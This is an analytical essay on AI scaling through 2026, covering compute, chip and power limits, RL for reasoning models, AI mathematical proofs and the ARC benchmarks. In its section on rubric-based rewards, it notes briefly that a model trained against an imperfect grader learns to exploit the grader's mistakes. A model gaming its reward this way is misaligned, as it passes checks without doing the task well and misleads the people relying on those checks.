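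Models write much faster than that. By 2024, OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such text risks model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. When each model learns only from the previous model's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation, and rare material disappears first. For example, if a word appears on average once per million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model that reproduced the frequencies in that sample would never use the word, and later models trained only on its output could not recover it.

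Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave good evidence in the same year that developers can avoid most of this collapse by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it. The rare word then stays in the training set for every later generation. Villalobos and colleagues treat such mixing as a partial remedy. Even if the mixture is stable, a new model may learn nothing from it that the old one had not already learned.

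For synthetic data to add knowledge, something has to separate the model's good outputs from its bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can do this. Genewein and colleagues compare the process to AlphaZero, which used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose those moves directly. A language model could similarly use extra compute to produce an answer, then train on it if it passes a check. RL also creates its data in this way, since every attempt at a task is a new example. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for instance, learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks in a simulated world. More compute therefore produces more training data where a good simulator or a reliable check exists.

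The data limit is thus a strong objection to the narrow claim that more pretraining will be enough, but a much weaker one to the broad claim. In 2023 Amodei, whose version of the hypothesis includes RL, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%. Genewein and colleagues think data could slow progress without stopping it, though they can't rule out a serious shortage. The difficulty is greatest in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive, such as drug development, where generated text can't replace the results of a clinical trial.

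### Chips and electricity

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes compute as effectively unbounded, because developers can add chips and train for longer. Supply chains put much closer limits on it. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
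|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through a network and between chips. It matters because larger models need more training steps in sequence, and extra chips can't run those steps at the same time. Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to become the limit first and chip production second.

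Epoch calculates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents, a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock at just over 15 million in January 2026. For the forecast to hold, one company would therefore have to devote more computing power to a single model than the world had four years earlier.

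Epoch AI's forecast is still within reach, but only if companies keep to their plans and then build several times more capacity. Epoch found in June 2026 that the record for the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It lists Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 and Meta's planned Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028. Those plans imply a slower doubling, about every ten months, with no new record between July 2026 and October 2027. On the same conversion, Hyperion could support a training run of about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. If the largest site then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 20 million equivalents by the start of 2030.

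Growth in the total supply of AI computing capacity has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

In 2024, the main limits on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Memory makers had sold almost all their output until 2026, and forecasts of annual growth in production or demand ranged from 45% to 60%. Computing capacity has grown faster than this, partly because each new chip is more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. A memory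 shortage could therefore limit the number of chips for years without stopping growth in compute.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest training runs of 2024, needed 27 megawatts. Two years later, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, about 40 times as much. Epoch expected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations to need about 6 gigawatts, assuming more efficient chips and longer runs. In 2025, it estimated that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, use 2 million chips and cost $200 billion, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported.

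Developers can probably afford the power. Epoch estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it runs, even if AI companies had to pay for new plants. Time is the bigger obstacle. A gas plant takes under two years to build, but the average wait for a grid connection in the United States had reached five years, and a new transmission line takes about ten. Companies can get around a local power shortage by splitting a training run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. The sites have to exchange updates after each batch of data, and Epoch judged that fibre links could carry this traffic at the necessary scale.

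### Money

Spending is rising faster than the supply of chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029. No company has ever had a budget of that size, so the growth rate has to fall within a few years, even if the business thrives.

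AI companies could delay the slowdown in two ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share, until they have nearly all of it. They can also move compute from one use to another. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. But customers need the same chips, and Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. More customers bring in more revenue to buy new chips, but leave fewer existing chips for training.

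The companies that build most of the data centres are also close to the limit of what they can fund from current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, use their reserves or raise money from investors, who would want evidence of future profits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that investment, compute and energy use could all keep growing on trend until 2030, but named a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

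### What growth remains if spending levels off

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, combining factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms (11.25 before rounding). If companies kept buying chips but stopped increasing their budgets, the investment factor would drop out and effective compute would grow 4.5-fold each year. Using a slightly more cautious factor of 4, Genewein and colleagues calculate that a job costing $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

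Improvements in algorithms, which are not a form of scaling, account for 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, compared with 38% for investment and 17% for hardware.

The calculation treats the factors as independent, although researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the connection with an equation from the economics of innovation:

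dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so experimental compute has to keep growing to hold the rate of progress steady. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of experimental compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

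When this is applied to the figures from Genewein and colleagues, the outlook under level spending is much worse. Physical compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which is 31% of the previous rate on a logarithmic scale. The algorithmic factor would slow to 31% on the same logarithmic scale, falling from 3 to about 1.4, so effective compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year.

| What continues | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gain after ten years | Time for a thousandfold gain |
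|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends | 11.25× | 32 billion× | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms, with level spending | 4.5× | 3.4 million× | 4.6 years |
| Hardware and investment, with no new algorithms | 3.75× | 550,000× | 5.2 years |
| Level spending, with algorithms slowing in proportion | 2.1× | 1,700× | 9.3 years |
| Hardware alone | 1.5× | 58× | 17 years |

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, agents would complete month-long tasks half the time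 in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033. Completing such tasks 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

The exact dates deserve little weight. The team tested the model by comparing large and small versions of just two LLM families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as a power law, but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Epoch's figures show no matching acceleration in training compute. Progress can therefore outpace growth in compute for a year or two, at least when developers find a productive new use for compute, as they did with RL. The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic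 research. If AI systems could replace human researchers and make much better use of each experiment, progress might speed up while spending stayed level.

Without that, a slowdown around 2030 has a large effect on when superintelligence is likely to arrive. Nobody knows how much effective compute it would take, or whether any amount would be enough. On present trends, effective compute grows slightly more than tenfold each year, while at 2.1-fold annual growth a tenfold increase takes about three years. If a forecaster gives equal probability to each of the next ten or so tenfold increases, the chance of reaching superintelligence in any given year is about three times higher before the slowdown than after it. A forecaster who expects it by 2030 and turns out to be wrong would therefore have to move the date back by much more than a few years.

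## 2024–2026: from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers changed how they used compute well before text, chips or money ran out. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, but Sutskever told Reuters the same week that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he said that pretraining "as we know it" would end because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel and mentioned agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible successors to pretraining.

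OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI published its scores beside those of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small model trained with RL to reason at length:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
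| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

More pretraining had clearly improved GPT-4.5, especially its factual knowledge, but a far cheaper model was much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and removed GPT-4.5 from its API within five months of release.

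A model can follow the scaling laws and still be a disappointing product. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, and the formula doesn't predict how much customers will value that improvement. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch argued that OpenAI could gain more, and sooner, by adding RL to a smaller model, and would return to larger runs once it had used up the easier gains.

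Pretraining also kept improving during this period. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind gave better pretraining part of the credit for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, and saw no sign of a limit ahead. Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining was still producing gains at Anthropic. Both men work for companies that sell the models, and neither published the scaling curves.

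### How a model learns to reason

The clearest public example of the new method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team applied RL directly to a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem that has a known answer or a set of tests, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before it answers.
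2. It writes 16 solutions. They differ because it draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns.
3. A simple program checks each solution and rewards correct results and the required layout.
4. The training algorithm compares each solution with the rest of the group. It makes the tokens of better-than-average solutions more likely and those of worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the solution's "advantage":

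A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for solution *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If four of the 16 solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in ten thousand attempts, the chance is 0.16%. This kind of RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

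DeepSeek did not teach R1-Zero any reasoning strategy. During training, the model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and abandon failing approaches, because solutions that did so were more often correct. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of 64 answers. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the main R1 model with some worked examples. The company later reported that the RL for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, under 4% of the GPU-hours used to train the base model.

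OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which gave few details of the training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the same contest and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for RL or for answering.

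Extra reasoning can replace a larger model only up to a point. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) found that a small model with more inference compute could beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was the better use of compute. The benefit also depends on how the system picks its final answer. A vote fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, while an automatic checker needs only one correct attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested a model's repeated attempts to fix real software faults. The share of faults for which at least one attempt passed the tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

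### What each gain costs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) came closest to a public scaling law for RL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted the success rate R, on problems held out from training, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is RL compute, and B sets how steep the curve is. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. A is the ceiling, which more compute of the same kind can't raise. The team used the early part of a run to accurately predict the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

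Most choices of method changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. However, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger base model also had a much higher ceiling, and surpassed the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer whose RL run is levelling off can therefore improve the pretraining.

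This can be reconciled with Amodei's claim, in February 2026, that Anthropic sees the same scaling in RL as in pretraining across a wide variety of tasks. If B is 1, raising compute from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid adds 41% of the total possible gain, the next tenfold increase adds another 41%, and the one after that adds only 8%. A developer in the middle of the curve would see a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis and could not tell from the line alone how soon it would bend. A success rate also can't exceed 100%, so steady gains can only continue if developers keep supplying harder problems, whereas pretraining loss has no comparable limit until it nears its floor.

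Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that improving models through RL takes a great deal of compute, even when scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare RL with inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Earlier studies had suggested that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. From these figures, Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

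That last figure is the product of two rough estimates, one based partly on work on board games, and assumes that RL methods stay as they were in 2024. His explanation of why RL is inefficient is more robust. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

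The compute needed to scale RL further also depends on how much RL already uses. DeepSeek could have multiplied R1-Zero's RL compute by ten and raised its total training compute by only 31%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 therefore came from scaling RL up from a very small base, which developers can't repeat with the same method.

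### Whether RL creates ability

RL may add no new ability if it only strengthens solutions that the base model already produces occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass-at-k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models usually caught up and overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

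Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and that RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. Given 50 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL-trained model never solves the second. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of approaches it tries.

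Critics replied that a base model with hundreds of attempts can guess a numerical answer. Yue's team had read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them, and they saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works. Wen and colleagues (2025) then credited an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, using another model to judge the reasoning. By that measure, RL-trained models stayed ahead of base models at every number of attempts. The result depends on how well the judging model spots faulty reasoning.

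The stronger counterevidence comes from longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many kinds of logic puzzle. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, pass-at-k sometimes fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

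*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) explains much of the disagreement. The team built artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only when the training problems were slightly beyond its existing ability. Training on problems it had already mastered made it more reliable, but it learned nothing from problems far beyond its ability. RL could also build on a type of content only if the model had seen at least a little of it in pretraining. Repeated RL on slightly harder problems each time could in principle take a model well beyond its original ability, but small experiments can't show how far.

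Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from frontier models. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and in the best fit, reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. If RL had only brought out a fixed amount of hidden ability, one would expect the jump and then a return to the old rate. The steeper trend suggests that RL did more than that, but developers were also increasing inference compute over the same months, and Epoch's data can't separate the causes.

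### From checkable tasks to other work

RL works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and most valuable work is not like that. Amodei expects training on a wider range of tasks to help models generalise, as broader data did in pretraining. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2 learned from a wide selection of web pages and could pick up patterns it had never seen. He thinks RL is following the same course, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He is 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is almost sure that models will learn to do this work too, citing the substantial transfer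 from checkable tasks that he says Anthropic already sees.

Independent evidence of transfer is mixed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other fields. But when the team trained one base model on mathematics alone, RL improved it in other fields too, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often made it worse there. RL thus transfers better than this kind of fine-tuning, at least in models of that size.

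Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which the companies had deliberately targeted. The fourth showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, which is also a programming test but gives the model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that gains depend on working conditions like those in training.

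Developers can also apply RL to tasks without clear answers by changing the source of the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a language model grade medical and scientific answers against a written list of criteria. This improved scores, but it rewards whatever satisfies the grader. A model trained hard enough against an imperfect grader learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and more compute makes that worse.

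### The mathematical results of 2026

RL and long reasoning have advanced furthest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had meanwhile corrected many problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for a rise of that size.

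Unlike an exercise with a known answer, the Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years. It asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time, and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the equations can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force, which covers two of the four versions of the official problem. Up to 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens, almost a tenth as much text as DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla. The computing cost millions of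 dollars.

The theorem is probably sound, because OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with the accompanying 166-page paper and found that the two don't match. For example, the paper claims to control a solution using four extra derivatives of the input, while the code needs five and reaches its weaker bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the check on the code gives no assurance about the paper. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

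How much the system relied on human work is also uncertain. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

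On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checking went further than for Navier–Stokes. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library. They then ran the proof through several separate checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.

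These results came much faster than informed people expected. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The results also rule out the view that models trained this way can only rearrange known solutions.

It is harder to tell whether the systems produced new ideas or applied existing ones with inhuman persistence, but another OpenAI result suggests persistence. In October, the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is logically well founded. Five outside physicists have since accepted the proof, although the written version remains unpublished. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, it builds on techniques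 that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no similar foundation for the second half of the problem and expects it to take much longer.

The Riemann proof may contain more new ideas. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, as he put it in a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or an unforeseen connection between fields. It is unclear whether this proof has either, because nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands it yet.

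The proofs are limited evidence about transfer, because mathematics written in Lean is the most checkable work there is. In the Navier–Stokes paper, a machine could check the proof but not the quality of the explanation, which was poor. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" and as it stands does not teach mathematicians much (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI published within days and may have put little effort into the writing, so this is only weak evidence that skill at proving theorems doesn't carry over to explaining them.

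### The narrow and broad claims after the shift

The narrow claim lost ground because developers found that RL and longer reasoning were a better use of their money. GPT-4.5 did not show that pretraining had stopped working, and nobody has publicly tested whether a model a hundred times larger would be far more capable. But the capabilities that now make superintelligence seem closer came from combining pretraining with RL and long reasoning. Pretraining still matters because it produces the occasional successes that RL strengthens. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, it also raised the level of performance at which RL stopped helping.

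The broad claim, which had always included RL, became much stronger because reasoning models moved from contest problems to some of the hardest open problems in mathematics within two years of o1. Sceptics can fairly answer that this progress depended on a change of method, because companies had to discover how to make RL work on language models before they could scale it. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the latest systems use only known methods. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its Navier–Stokes model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", but that description leaves open how much of the difference came from compute.

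Superintelligence would also require skill at work such as drug development or company strategy, where results can take years to judge. The broad claim depends there on skills carrying over from checkable tasks. The best public evidence that they do comes from models far smaller than the ones now proving theorems.

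## 2024–2026: whether models generalise and keep learning as people do

Critics of the claim that scaling alone can lead to superintelligence think that present models learn in the wrong way, and that more compute will not correct this. Models need far more examples than people do, and they sometimes fail at tasks much easier than ones they have just completed. They also stop learning when training ends, so a model does not get better at a job by doing it. Developers can partly make up for this with reinforcement learning on tasks where they can supply endless practice and check the results automatically, but a superintelligence would also have to master work for which no such practice exists.

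### Marcus and Chollet

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that neural networks needed too many examples to learn a concept. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can immediately say whether they have any schmisters. The neural networks of the time learned from thousands or millions of labelled examples and could not learn from a definition. Marcus also thought that what they learned was shallow. For instance, networks that had mastered the video game Breakout did badly when researchers moved the paddle slightly.

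GPT-3 handled the first example two years later, when Brown and colleagues gave it definitions of invented words and it could generally use them in a sentence. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that the scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that they measure word prediction, not comprehension. He proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The title was a poor forecast, given what models achieved over the next four years. Marcus has since argued that leading models are themselves hybrids because they write and run programs. That is a fair description, but they learned to do this through pretraining and RL, which the broad claim allows.

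François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, put the objection in a form that others could test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill from intelligence. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

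intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

for tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill. Priors are the relevant knowledge it has at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from that experience. Chollet defines all three through the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, but the formula makes clear why scaling did not impress him. Training a model on a million similar problems raises its score and also raises the denominator.

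### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. In one puzzle, the inputs contain green lines on a black background. In the outputs, every area that the lines completely enclose has turned yellow, while shapes with a gap stay unfilled. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only knowledge that young children have, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

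People recruited online solve 64% to 76% of these puzzles on average, depending on the set. The best program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20%. GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o, four years later, scored about 5%, so better pretraining had barely helped. Specialised contest entries did better, and the best one in 2024 scored 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, at about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him but disagrees, arguing that a system can solve ARC puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. It says this is rarely possible elsewhere, because nobody can test solutions to most real problems in advance. The argument has some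 merit, since o3 wrote 1,024 solutions to each puzzle in its most expensive setting. OpenAI had also trained the December version on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule depends on context. At least two people in a test group of 400 solved every puzzle, and the average person solved about 60%. The released o3 scored about 3%. By the end of the year, the winning contest entry had reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% at $0.81, and the company Poetiq raised this to 54% at $31 by having the model repeatedly criticise and revise its answers. A year later GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows. (ARC Prize is the non-profit that Chollet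 co-founded to run the tests.)

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The third version replaced puzzles with games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the player took and squaring the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. This scoring makes the test a fairly direct measure of the experience term in Chollet's formula.

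The human figure of 100% means that some people solved each game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%.

OpenAI published that estimate in July while trying to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the hidden games. The company blamed the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's choices back. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only past moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest of these once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries (which it calls compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%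 to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation published both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where Astra chooses which notes to carry forward, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The higher score also cost less, $18,817 against $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so $18,817 would have paid for more than a thousand attempts.

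The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies or measuring progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, was still very large.

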